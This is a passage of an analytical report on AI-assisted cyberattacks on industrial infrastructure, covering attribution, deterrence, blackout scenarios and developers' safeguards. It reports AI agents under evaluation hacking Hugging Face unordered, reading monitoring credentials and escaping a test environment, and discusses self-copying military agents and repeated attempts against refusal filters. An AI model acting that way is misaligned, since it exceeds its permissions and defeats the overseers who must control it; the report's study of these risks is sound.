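Dragos and the agencies seem to disagree about what AI contributed. Dragos reported in May 2026 that current models gave attackers no new industrial capability, and complained of hype about autonomous AI disrupting infrastructure. The agencies called AI-generated scripts an evolution in attackers' capabilities, "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to attack industrial systems.

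Most of this disagreement arises because Dragos compared the AI's work with what skilled human attackers can already do, while the agencies were concerned with how much skill an attacker now needs. AI can let less skilled people carry out attacks even if it does nothing a skilled attacker couldn't do. Dragos also agrees with the agencies about expertise, since it found that the Monterrey attacker had no meaningful knowledge of OT and that Claude supplied it. In both cases the attackers relied on familiar weaknesses, such as poor passwords and equipment that was too easy to reach.

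They may still differ over the size of the effect, which neither measured. Nobody knows whether the Monterrey attacker would have noticed the gateway without Claude, or how long that would have taken. The RAND trial had a comparison group and found little measurable benefit, but its tasks did not include running a plant. The agencies may be right to say "dramatically", but that is their judgement, and they published no figures to support it.

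Dragos' finding may also be out of date. It came out before the advisory and about five months before the Booz Allen test in which AI models moved real equipment. A model that can do this in a laboratory has some industrial ability, even if human engineers can already do the same. However, Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks, so it had a commercial reason to make AI sound more dangerous. Its caution is more credible because it criticised the hype instead.

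Brian Proctor, the chief executive of Frenos, told Greig that time had replaced expertise as the barrier to attackers. He called the activity against Siemens controllers the first half of an operation and said the second half "is cheap once the first half is done". This is plausible if the attacker only wants to stop a pump, but access to a controller does not make Assante and Lee's second stage easy for someone planning an explosion.

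### How investigators can tell that AI was used

The best evidence of AI use comes from an attacker's own computers. At Monterrey, investigators were fortunate to have the scripts and enough related material to reconstruct how the attacker divided the work between Claude and GPT. According to Check Point's *AI Attacks Are No Longer Experimental*, researchers learned what had happened only after recovering material from servers the attacker controlled.

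AI companies can also look for evidence in the activity on their users' accounts. Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts involved, according to Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*. The 2025 espionage report was also based on Anthropic's records of Claude use. But no company has such records for an open-weight model that attackers run on their own machines.

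AI software on an attacker's server is weaker evidence, because it shows that the attacker had access to a model but not what the model was for. Trend Micro's *APT Activity Roundup 2026* describes one group that installed an AI coding tool on the server it used to control its attacks. The group's programs also contained comments that appeared to be AI-generated.

Investigators can also look for signs of AI use in the style of the attacker's files. In a campaign whose targets included municipal water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador, Unit 42 saw an attacker run a numbered series of scripts as successive attempts failed. In a Brazilian campaign, it found variants of an attack program with names that included the words "creative" and "careful". Unit 42 took both as signs of AI use. In the Mexican case, it also found a chat interface for AI models on the attackers' infrastructure, which supported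 the inference.

Style alone can mislead, because people number their drafts too. If investigators initially think a person and an AI model are equally likely to have written a set of scripts, and such numbering appears in 60% of AI-written sets and 20% of human-written ones, finding it raises the probability of AI authorship from 50% to 75%. That still leaves a one in four chance that a person wrote them. These percentages are invented, and nobody seems to have published real ones. The real rates would also change as people adopted the models' style or told the models to avoid it.

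Finding no trace of AI is even weaker evidence about whether attackers used it. A victim usually sees what an attacker did on its network, but a command looks the same whether a person or a model wrote it. If an attacker used AI only to understand a manual, the victim's computers would hold no record of that. Suppose, again for illustration, that attackers use AI in half of all intrusions and investigators find clear evidence of it in one in ten of those. An investigation that finds nothing should then lower the estimated probability of AI use only from 50% to about 47%.

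Documented cases probably also over-represent careless attackers. The operators in the Mexican campaign that Unit 42 studied left their chat interface open to the public internet. A disciplined intelligence service would try to avoid that mistake, so its use of AI might stay hidden for years. The public record is therefore a poor guide to how often attackers use AI, and perhaps also to how well the best of them use it.

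### Refrigerators, ships and the autumn of 2026

On 11 and 12 October 2026, attackers changed settings on refrigeration controllers in French supermarkets. IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026) reports that more than 700 shops were affected, with fires, damaged equipment and food losses in the tens of millions of euros. *A new cold war* (McLaughlin, 2026) gives lower figures from the retailers, of 150 to 200 Intermarché shops and nearly 100 Coopérative U shops. On 9 November, France blamed a unit of the Iranian Revolutionary Guard Corps' cyber command. A broader wave of attacks on refrigeration equipment followed across Europe that month.

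Fires make this more serious than most attacks that only stop a service, but the evidence that AI helped is thin. The security company Recorded Future tracks CyberAv3ngers, the group that Unit 42 blames for the campaign against American and British water and energy organisations. It thinks the group probably belongs to the unit that France named. In October it found chat applications for Persian speakers and software that gives access to several AI models through one interface, both on infrastructure the group probably uses. It also saw servers connected with the group communicating with servers that host Claude.

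Recorded Future had not confirmed any specific misuse of Claude. It also had not independently linked the group's infrastructure to the refrigeration attacks or determined whether AI played a role in them, according to *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption* (Sabin, 2026). An Israeli incident responder told NPR that AI appeared to be helping Iranian hackers quickly learn how to manipulate refrigeration equipment.

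The group's interest in AI is better established. In October 2024, OpenAI banned accounts that it linked to CyberAv3ngers, whose members had used ChatGPT to research industrial equipment and draft scripts. If Recorded Future is right, the group has since moved from ordinary chatbot accounts to a shared system that it controls. That would make it easier to switch models when a company bans an account.

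Claroty, another industrial security company, tested how much AI could have helped with the refrigerators. It told Sabin that it had recreated six months of manual research on one maker's refrigeration equipment with AI in 28 minutes, for about $6. That suggests AI could have saved the attackers a great deal of time, if they used it. But Claroty had an advantage over an attacker starting from nothing, because it already had the results of the manual research and knew what a good answer looked like.

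Other attackers have let AI do more of the work. ARTEX, a freely available AI agent, carries out break-ins largely by itself, and IntelFusions reports that the FBI has warned of criminals using it. Recorded Future counted 2,978 servers running ARTEX on 19 November, up from 1,506 four weeks earlier. Some may belong to companies testing their own security, and the count does not measure how many attacks took place or how many operators have tried the tool on infrastructure.

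American officials are also investigating suspected Iranian links to cyberattacks on as many as 50 commercial ships. Sean Tufts of Claroty thinks geopolitics has increased industrial hacking more than AI has. He told Sabin that Iranian hackers have "taken the gloves off". The war with Iran gave them a stronger motive in the same year that AI models became much better at hacking, so the rise in attacks alone does not show how much AI contributed.

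## How AI changes who could cause deaths, and on what scale

Better tools make little difference to an attacker who has no reason to use them, or too much to lose. In the earlier formula, P × B > C + q × R, AI raises the chance of success (P) and lowers the cost (C). It does not directly change the harm from retaliation (R), and attackers differ most in how much they fear retaliation.

### Four kinds of attacker

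The table applies the formula to four attackers, with and without AI. All the numbers are illustrative. B, the value of success, is 100 for every attacker, although the gang wants a ransom and the others want the effect of the attack itself.

| Attacker | P | C | q × R | Net result without AI | Net result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major state in peacetime | 50% → 70% | 20 → 10 | 50% × 400 = 200 | −170 | −140 |
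| State already at war with the target | 30% → 50% | 25 → 10 | 50% × 20 = 10 | −5 | +30 |
| Criminal gang | 10% → 20% | 4 → 2 | 10% × 50 = 5 | +1 | +13 |
| Group that does not fear retaliation | 1% → 20% | 30 → 10 | 0 | −29 | +10 |

The major state still loses heavily by attacking. Even an attack that took no resources and was certain to work would leave it 100 worse off, so more skilled hackers would not make attacking worthwhile. It might instead choose a smaller attack, for which it expects a milder response. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) assumes an attacker of this kind, a state that wants to be able to black out part of the American grid in a crisis, causing billions of dollars in losses but not enough damage to make retaliation certain. Deterrence may therefore limit the size of an attack without preventing it, and a medium-sized blackout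 can still kill people.

A state already at war has less to fear, though it may have easier ways to do damage, as Russia did in Ukraine. But no Iranian missile is known to reach Minnesota, so hacking is one of the few ways Iran could disrupt life there. Stronger states also use hacking. CSIS's *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure* mentions a reported American cyberattack on Venezuela's power supply during an operation there. The figure of 20 for R is probably too low for an attack that killed hundreds of civilians, because wars can escalate.

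Criminals already find attacks profitable, and AI mainly lets them carry out more. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) identifies skilled labour as the main limit on the number of attacks and argues that AI is removing that limit. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) adds that a gang can profit despite a very low success rate if attempts are cheap. For example, if an attempt costs $5 and a successful one brings in $1 million, the gang makes money even if only one attempt in 100,000 works, because the average return is $10 per attempt. A gang working this way might never check who its victims are, and some would be hospitals.

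AI changes the last row most. That row could describe a terrorist group, or one person who expects to die or thinks nobody will find them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) suggests that such attackers may be more willing than states to attack infrastructure because they fear retaliation less. Lack of skill has held them back more than threats have, and AI can supply some of that skill.

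Whether AI makes an attack worthwhile depends on how much it raises P, the chance of success. With a cost of 10, the group needs P to be above 10%, so an AI model that raised it only to 5% would not be enough. A 20% chance is more plausible for shutting down a hospital's computers than for blowing up a refinery, because no published test shows a model working out which change would make a particular plant dangerous. Guns and bombs also remain simpler for most people who want to kill. AI can help defenders too, and *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) predicts the biggest gains for small organisations short of money and expertise. These organisations run much of the infrastructure, so P would fall again if they actually got that help.

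### Wrong or missing blame

For the major state in the table, attribution matters more than skill. With AI's help, it would attack if it thought the chance of being identified, q, was below 15%. At 15%, its expected loss from punishment (15% of 400) equals its expected gain before punishment, 60. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that AI-assisted attacks may be harder to trace and so more tempting.

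A plausible reason is that investigators often recognise a group by the code it reuses, its working habits and its mistakes. Attackers who use a model to write new tools for every attack leave fewer of these clues, and unrelated groups that use the same model may look alike. But intelligence agencies also have informants and intercepted messages, which AI-written code does not affect. Nobody seems to have measured whether q has fallen, or by how much.

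Victims can also blame the wrong party, or blame somebody for an accident. In November 2026 the United States had more than a week of outages, including a day-long Microsoft failure and a halt to flights nationwide. *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026) describes widespread fear of an attack, although officials had found no evidence that the outages were deliberate or connected. President Trump attributed the halt to flights to very old equipment that "had a heart attack".

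False blame weakens deterrence because states that hold back may be punished anyway. Suppose the major state believes there is a 10% chance that its rival will punish it for someone else's attack even if it does nothing. Attacking then raises its risk of punishment by only 40 percentage points, and the expected extra punishment falls from 200 to 160, which is still enough to deter it. The greater danger may be a war over mistaken blame. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also links this danger to the difficulty of attributing AI-driven attacks.

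The attack on the British power plant shows how easily suspicion can settle on one country. Britain had let the United States conduct defensive operations against Iran from British bases, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Iran-Linked Hackers Blamed for Cyberattack That Shut Down UK Power Plant*. That gave Iran a motive, but it also made Iran an obvious suspect if anyone else attacked a British plant that month. Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director, told Axios he worried that if AI both carries out attacks and detects them, leaders might trust the AI's findings too much.

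### Attacks that nobody ordered

Threats can deter only attacks that someone decides to carry out, but an AI agent might cause an outage without anyone deciding to, as Nakasone warned. In a network of old industrial equipment, a routine scan might be enough to cause one.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI technology, without orders to do so (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026). The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). They also got into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring. Fortune (2026) reports that one of the models had escaped from its test environment at other times. Anthropic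 and Meta have since disclosed that their models also hacked real systems during testing.

Hugging Face does not operate equipment such as pumps or turbines, so the incident is evidence about control of agents, not about physical harm. But the companies involved were well funded, were running tests on their own systems, and had strong reasons to avoid embarrassment. A military unit working secretly in a foreign network would probably find it harder to monitor its agents, because frequent contact with them could expose the operation.

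Small risks also add up across networks. If an agent has a 1% chance of accidentally causing an outage in each network, a state with agents in 100 networks has about a 63% chance of causing at least one outage. A victim whose water supply failed during a crisis would have no way to tell that the outage was accidental. The state responsible could hardly explain the mistake without admitting that it was also inside the other 99 networks. Fear of retaliation may still persuade a cautious government not to put agents in such networks at all.

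### What a $100 billion blackout would take

*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation, considers an extreme case in which an attack causes $100 billion in economic damage. It estimates that this would require a blackout affecting about 100 million people for roughly a week, some 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid.

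The 2015 blackout in Ukraine cut power to about 225,000 customers for up to six hours, or at most 1.35 million customer-hours. A week without power for 100 million people is 16.8 billion person-hours, about 12,000 times as much. A customer can be a whole household, so the true ratio is somewhat lower.

GovAI examined two ways an attacker could cause a blackout on this scale. The attacker could physically damage important equipment, some of which takes months to replace, or start a failure that spreads across the grid and then keep interfering while operators try to restore supply. Without that continued interference, power would probably return too soon, as it did in New York about a day after the 2003 blackout began.

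The limit on both routes is the capacity to coordinate many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets, rather than a single difficult technical step that an AI model might suddenly make easy. Power companies use different equipment, and the attacker has to get into enough of their networks, stay hidden in all of them and act at the right moment. One indication of the work involved is a 2016 New York Times report that thousands of military and intelligence staff had helped draw up a US plan to disable Iran's air defences, communications and parts of its power grid.

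Other estimates also involve many targets. In a 2015 scenario by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and Cambridge University, attackers damage 50 generators and leave 93 million people without power. Insurance Journal reports an estimated cost of $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the worst version. Bauer, Pileggi and Sekar argue in *Securing the Grid* that experts disagree about threats to the grid because they model them inconsistently. None of these totals therefore deserves much confidence, though the finding that attackers would need to hit many targets is better supported than the cost estimates.

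GovAI thinks the most capable states may already be able to carry out a cyberattack that causes $100 billion in damage, but that fear of retaliation or escalation significantly constrains them outside active conflict. It is therefore unsure what effect giving them better AI would have. A model good enough to let less skilled attackers cause that much damage would probably create worse dangers in other fields.

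This matters for capability thresholds, the levels of AI ability at which developers add safeguards. GovAI concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly safeguards designed around it. Attacks that cause $10 billion in damage look qualitatively easier and may be a more useful threshold. The 2003 blackout, though accidental, was about that size. It affected some 50 million people, and an official inquiry estimated that it cost the United States $4–10 billion.

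### Whether teams of agents remove the limit

If coordination is the limit, AI agents seem well suited to removing it, because attackers can copy a trained model, unlike a trained engineer. A hundred runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's Zero Energy range would cost about $17,000 at the median cost per run. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes agents already working "at a speed and scale physically impossible for human teams". However, its main evidence is the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which people still chose the targets.

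For an attacker, staying hidden in many networks is harder than finding the labour to break into them. If each intrusion has a 2% chance of being discovered in a month, and one discovery alerts everyone, the attacker has only a 13% chance of staying hidden in 100 networks for that month. If AI agents did the same work in a tenth of the time and were no easier to notice, that chance would rise to about 82%. But evading detection is the skill that improved least in Irregular's tests, and copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes in every network.

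The attacker also needs to know which combination of failures would spread through the grid. That depends on how much power is flowing where on a particular day, and no published test has measured whether AI models can identify such combinations for a real grid. So agents will probably help attackers first by doing work that would otherwise need more people, and may do little for now to help them predict which failures would spread.

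Johns Hopkins APL (2025), an American research laboratory, argues that solar panels and batteries spread across the country can multiply the targets an attacker must disrupt on the grid. The benefit shrinks if one company controls thousands of them from the same system. In 2019, the GAO, which audits the US federal government for Congress, found that regulators had set the threshold for full grid cybersecurity requirements without assessing the risk of a coordinated attack on many scattered targets.

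### Why money is a poor measure of deaths

NotPetya, a destructive program that Russian military intelligence released in Ukraine in 2017, spread around the world and caused more than $10 billion in damage by the American government's estimate. No death has a confirmed link to it. The 2024 attack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals, contributed to a patient's death and cost about £33 million by Synnovis's estimate. NotPetya cost more than 200 times as much because it stopped shipping and factories.

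A large blackout would kill people, whereas an attack on banks might do just as much economic damage and kill almost nobody. The 2003 blackout caused about 90 additional deaths among New York's eight million residents in roughly a day. At that rate, a week without power for 100 million people would cause nearly 8,000 deaths. The toll could be much higher, because hospital generators would run out of fuel and water pumps would stop, or lower if people had time to leave.

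A threshold set only in dollars would therefore miss the most likely deaths. A model that doubled the number of successful attacks on hospitals might roughly double the deaths from ransomware without any one attack causing close to $10 billion in damage. An attack on a small water system could fall just as far below the threshold and still make a town ill. A better measure would count how many people lose heat, safe water or emergency care, and for how long.

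### The industry warning of August 2026

AI companies, too, predict more frequent attacks on hospitals and water plants. On 27 August 2026, more than 100 organisations signed OpenAI's open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. They expected AI-enabled attacks to become "far more widespread and sophisticated" within months and named hospitals and water treatment plants among the services at risk. They wrote that old flaws, weak logins and unpatched software had left these services exposed, and that defenders had limited time to use AI to fix these weaknesses.

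The letter's signatories asked AI companies for funding, hands-on support and responsible access to models. They asked governments for money, coordination and intelligence, and urged them to "impose costs on attackers". This is the letter's only mention of deterrence, which would have the least effect on groups with nothing to lose. The letter does not mention deaths or physical damage, and it gives no data to support its forecast.

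Many of the letter's signatories sell the AI or security products it recommends. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, as well as security vendors, banks and insurers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026). Gizmodo pointed out that the industry was racing to release the same technology it was warning about, and that its main solution was more AI. Sabin (2026), in *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats*, found no commitments, deadlines or specific investments in the letter. The letter appeared only a month after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

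The forecast may still be right. AI developers see their unreleased models before anyone else does, and banks lose money when attacks succeed. But the letter is better evidence of what these companies expect, and of what they want others to pay for, than of how many people are in danger.

### Military agents and the case for doubt

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) fear attacks on a larger scale than a series of criminal ones, carried out by software that plans and executes military cyber operations without human direction. They knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed such an agent, but thought that AI tools could already handle nearly every stage of an intrusion and that the remaining work was mostly combining those tools.

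They expect states to aim these agents at electricity, fuel and water supplies, because threatening mass civilian deaths is a powerful way to coerce an enemy. A small state without nuclear weapons might also want an agent that would retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed its government. Fear of falling behind would then push states to field agents before testing them properly.

In their argument, an escaped software agent could be catastrophic because it can copy itself, whereas a robot weapon that escapes control eventually runs out of fuel or ammunition. The agent could put copies on computers around the world, split its work among them and replace any that defenders removed, so nobody could be sure of having found every copy.

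Dubber and Lazar answer three objections. The first is that such agents would be too fragile. They reply that network traffic follows clear rules, and that WannaCry and NotPetya, two simple self-spreading programs that could not adapt, caused more than $14 billion in damage in 2017. The second is that large AI models would be too conspicuous to spread. They reply that thieves have moved hundreds of gigabytes out of large companies unnoticed. The third is that a treaty would work, which they doubt because states could not verify compliance and code leaks easily. They concede that a model spread across many distant machines would run slowly, but regard this as an engineering problem.

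The Hugging Face incident makes their account of escape more credible than it was in 2025, though breaking into another company's servers is still far short of surviving across the internet while people around the world try to remove the agent. Their account of physical harm is less developed. They call the final stage, in which the agent achieves its aim, the weakest link. Their worked example ends with an agent wiping an electoral commission's records, which doesn't require it to understand a turbine or get past a relief valve.

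Sceptics' best evidence is that major attacks on infrastructure are hard to carry out. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, judged that a major attack on the US grid would be extremely difficult and would take months of planning and a team with broad expertise. In 2007 American government engineers wrecked a large generator with commands sent by computer, but they had first turned off its protective equipment. Even the skilled attackers in Kyiv in 2016 and at the Saudi plant in 2017 made mistakes that spoiled their attacks. An AI agent that copied itself to 1,000 plants might have to learn each plant's systems separately.

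This argument holds well for explosions and mass poisonings, but much less well for the loss of a service, because hospitals around the world run the same office software. WannaCry disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts in 2017 without specifically targeting them. Ghafur and colleagues (2019) found no rise in deaths afterwards, but most of the disruption lasted only about a week, partly because a researcher found a way to stop the program on the first day of the attack. An AI agent that could rewrite its own code might be harder to stop.

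## Limits on AI models and access for defenders

When an attacker uses a commercial AI model, every request passes through computers that the developer or its partners control. The developer can refuse the request, close the account, or decide not to sell the model. These measures do nothing against attackers who use other tools, but they help protect every plant at once, including small waterworks whose staff have no time to think about AI.

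### Thresholds for dangerous models

Developers reserve their strictest safeguards for models that pass a threshold. Most of their cyber thresholds describe what a model can do, according to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose six members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Lawmakers have tended to base thresholds on harm, measured in deaths, injuries and damage. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind entries below paraphrase the wording the forum recorded in January 2026.

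| Rule | Test | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automates whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Without human help, finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems, or invents and carries out new attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | Safeguards during development too |
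| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Safeguards and a review before general release |
| Anthropic, voluntary policy | No cyber threshold | Nothing specific to cyber |
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Published safety plans and incident reports |
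| New York, RAISE Act | Close to California's | Similar duties from January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical systems, with no casualty figure | Risk tiers set by the developer, safeguards, and incident reports |

Anthropic's entry is surprising because no company has done more to restrict a model over cyber risks. The forum's January list still showed a cyber threshold for the company, but Anthropic rewrote its policy in February. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might sabotage their users, and automated research, but not for cyberattacks. It uses "catastrophic risk" for harms such as "existential threats", so poisoning a town would fall well short. Anthropic covers cyberattacks in a separate document, written to comply with the law. Anthropic says this document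 has its own capability tiers.

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and it sets fines for those that break the commitments in their plans, as Anthropic explained when it endorsed the bill. The law does not ban a model that could kill 50 people. New York's legislature first set the threshold in its own act at 100 deaths or serious injuries, but amendments agreed with the governor brought the act close to California's and apparently lowered the threshold to 50.

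The EU code has no minimum number of deaths for incident reports either. A developer that signs it must report a single death linked to its model within ten days, and a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for the Californian law and the EU code, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. OpenAI's older, voluntary Preparedness Framework, which contains the High and Critical thresholds, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The death figures differ by a factor of at least 20, but the top cyber tier in the *Frontier Governance Framework* has the same wording as Critical. This suggests that the casualty figures have little influence on what OpenAI tests for.

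### What happened when Astra crossed the line

OpenAI has applied its Critical threshold once, to Astra, which was then unreleased. On 7 August 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)). It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of the model's tool use.

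The delays were fairly short. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for the company's newest models, while its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. The delays were partly a response to the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI says Astra played no role. If the new monitoring flags a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it covers.

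OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded on 1 September that the model did meet the threshold and needed stronger safeguards for release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, had called the Critical threshold "extremely high" and the High one vague. OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Astra was still released after crossing the most serious threshold, but with some weeks of extra security work and stricter conditions for release. That may be reasonable if the safeguards hold, but outsiders can't easily check whether they do, because AISI disabled Astra's cyber safeguards before testing it on Zero Energy. Nobody seems to have published how much the safeguards lower its success rate there.

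### Counting deaths or testing skills

Developers can already test a model on a cyber range, but they cannot run a test based on deaths, even though deaths are what people care about. They would have to estimate how many attackers will use the model, what they will attack, and whether a relief valve will work during an attack. The Frontier Model Forum likewise says that risk thresholds in general measure risk directly, but that estimates of future risk are too uncertain to apply reliably.

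The threshold of 50 deaths in one incident also excludes the deaths most clearly linked to cyberattacks so far. Those in American hospitals were spread over many ransomware attacks, and the Synnovis attack contributed to only one known death. An attack that caused a blackout as deadly as New York's in 2003, which led to about 90 additional deaths, would meet the threshold, though prosecutors would struggle to identify the victims. It would probably also meet the damage threshold, since $1 billion is a tenth of the level GovAI thought might be useful.

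California's definition covers a cyberattack only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. A person directed Claude throughout the Monterrey intrusion, so if it had killed 60 people, lawyers could have argued that the definition did not cover it.

Capability thresholds have the opposite weakness, because a model can cross one without being useful for hurting people. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds don't mention operational technology (OT) or safety systems, so a model that was mediocre at breaking into networks but very good at working out which valve would burst a particular vessel might cross neither. Among the forum's members, Microsoft comes closest to covering this, since its High level includes help with destructive attacks on critical infrastructure. The forum also found that companies had not agreed what counts as "significant" help,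 and that they mostly consider unskilled attackers, although skilled ones could do the most damage.

A model's capability is still a better trigger for limits than a casualty figure, because a developer can act on it before anyone is hurt. A casualty figure is more useful earlier, for choosing which capabilities to test. For example, working backwards from 50 deaths at a chemical plant soon leads to the steps where an attacker must understand the chemical process and defeat its protections, and public tests provide the least information about those steps.

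### Filters, monitoring and identity checks

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and add filters, which are separate programs that check what goes into and comes out of the model. The filters for Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic sells to the public, sort security work into four groups, according to IT Brief New Zealand. They are meant to block prohibited uses, which include ransomware and sabotage of physical equipment, and "high-risk dual use", meaning work that could help attackers or defenders but is too dangerous to offer everyone. They allow many defensive and general IT tasks.

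Legitimate engineers ask the same questions as attackers. A technician who inherits an undocumented pump controller needs to know how to read its logic, recover a lost password and change a set point safely. Someone who has broken in needs to know the same things, and it may be impossible to tell from the request alone which of them is asking.

Even with an accurate filter, most blocked requests will therefore come from honest people. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose that one security request in 1,000 is malicious, and that a filter stops 95% of malicious requests and 2% of legitimate ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it would stop 95 of the 100 malicious ones and 1,998 legitimate ones, or about 21 legitimate requests for every malicious one. Loosening the filter would help the technician but let more attackers through.

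An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 20 independent attempts have a 64% chance of at least one success. Refusals in the RAND trial were this kind of obstacle, and they seriously slowed only about one in five AI users, though newer filters may be stricter.

This is why account monitoring matters. If each blocked attempt in the example also carried a 10% chance of the account being closed, the attacker's chance of ever getting through on that account would fall to about 34%. The attacker could open another account, but would have to start again and might leave more evidence.

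Monitoring catches serious attackers, but often after they have done some damage. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes operations that Anthropic disrupted, including a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates producing tools to exploit software flaws. In the Monterrey case, the reported bans came after Gambit recovered the attacker's files, so investigators outside the company may have been essential.

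Identity checks base access on who the user is rather than what they ask. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber gives approved security specialists fuller use of its models, and Anthropic has a similar scheme for verified defenders. A large power company can prove what it does and has staff to complete an application, but a town with one part-time water operator may never apply and would then get the same refusals as any unverified user. Verification also cannot stop misuse by a malicious employee or someone who steals an approved user's login.

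### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The strictest measure short of abandoning a model is to release it only to chosen users. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Through Project Glasswing, it gave about 50 organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Cisco and the Linux Foundation, access to the model for defensive work. Each had to meet security requirements first, according to Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026). Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

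Starting with software makers was sensible. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, every hospital that installs the update benefits, including those outside Glasswing. Operators and suppliers in power, water and health care joined in June, when Anthropic added about 150 organisations. By then participants had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's count, reported in Digital Watch's *Anthropic expands AI cybersecurity programme for critical infrastructure*. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* reports that Anthropic considered the new bottleneck to be checking, disclosing and patching flaws rather than finding them.

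It is less clear how much of this needed Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations disclosed 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But the programme also brought a surge of spending on the search, and older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, heavily checked software for transferring data, had reportedly already used several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Some researchers told Fortune (2026) that existing models could already do much of what Anthropic was worried about.

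*The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to Congress by the head of the Frontier Model Forum, argued that the new models were on a long-standing trend and should have surprised nobody. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. But Meserole's evidence was mainly about general programming and finding flaws, while Epoch AI's index mostly measures exploitation, which is turning a known flaw into a working attack.

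Mythos Preview was clearly better than models already on sale at exploiting flaws, which is a good argument for restricting it. A defender who finds a flaw can start fixing it, but an attacker also has to exploit it. Defenders outside the programme could have done much of the searching for flaws with the models already on sale.

Defenders who rely on restricted models risk losing access to them. Cyber Security News reported that on 12 June 2026 Anthropic unexpectedly suspended Glasswing partners' access to its newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and said it was working with the US government to restore it. A utility that relied on one of those models for daily monitoring would have had to manage without it, with no notice.

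Other programmes try to reach smaller operators:

- Anthropic is offering up to $15 million in credits to American state, local, tribal and territorial governments, StateScoop reports. Smaller ones can apply for up to $100,000 each, and there may be extra places for large bodies such as power and water districts.
- OpenAI has committed $1 billion to subsidised access for water systems, electricity providers, local governments and other essential services, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026).
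- The US government announced a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle in July, which uses frontier models to send defenders prioritised information about threats and fixes, according to S&P Global.

At the maximum grant, $15 million would cover 150 governments, while the United States has about 50,000 community water systems. OpenAI's sum is much larger, but credits pay for the use of a model, and a waterworks without technical staff also needs someone to read the results and visit the pumps. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the policy research group IAPS, recommends extending programmes like Glasswing to OT, where flaws may be in equipment that utilities rarely update.

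### How soon open-weight models catch up

All these controls depend on the developer running the model. Once a company publishes an open-weight model, anyone can remove its safeguards and run it privately, and the company cannot withdraw it. The controls on the best models therefore protect infrastructure only until an open-weight model can do the same things.

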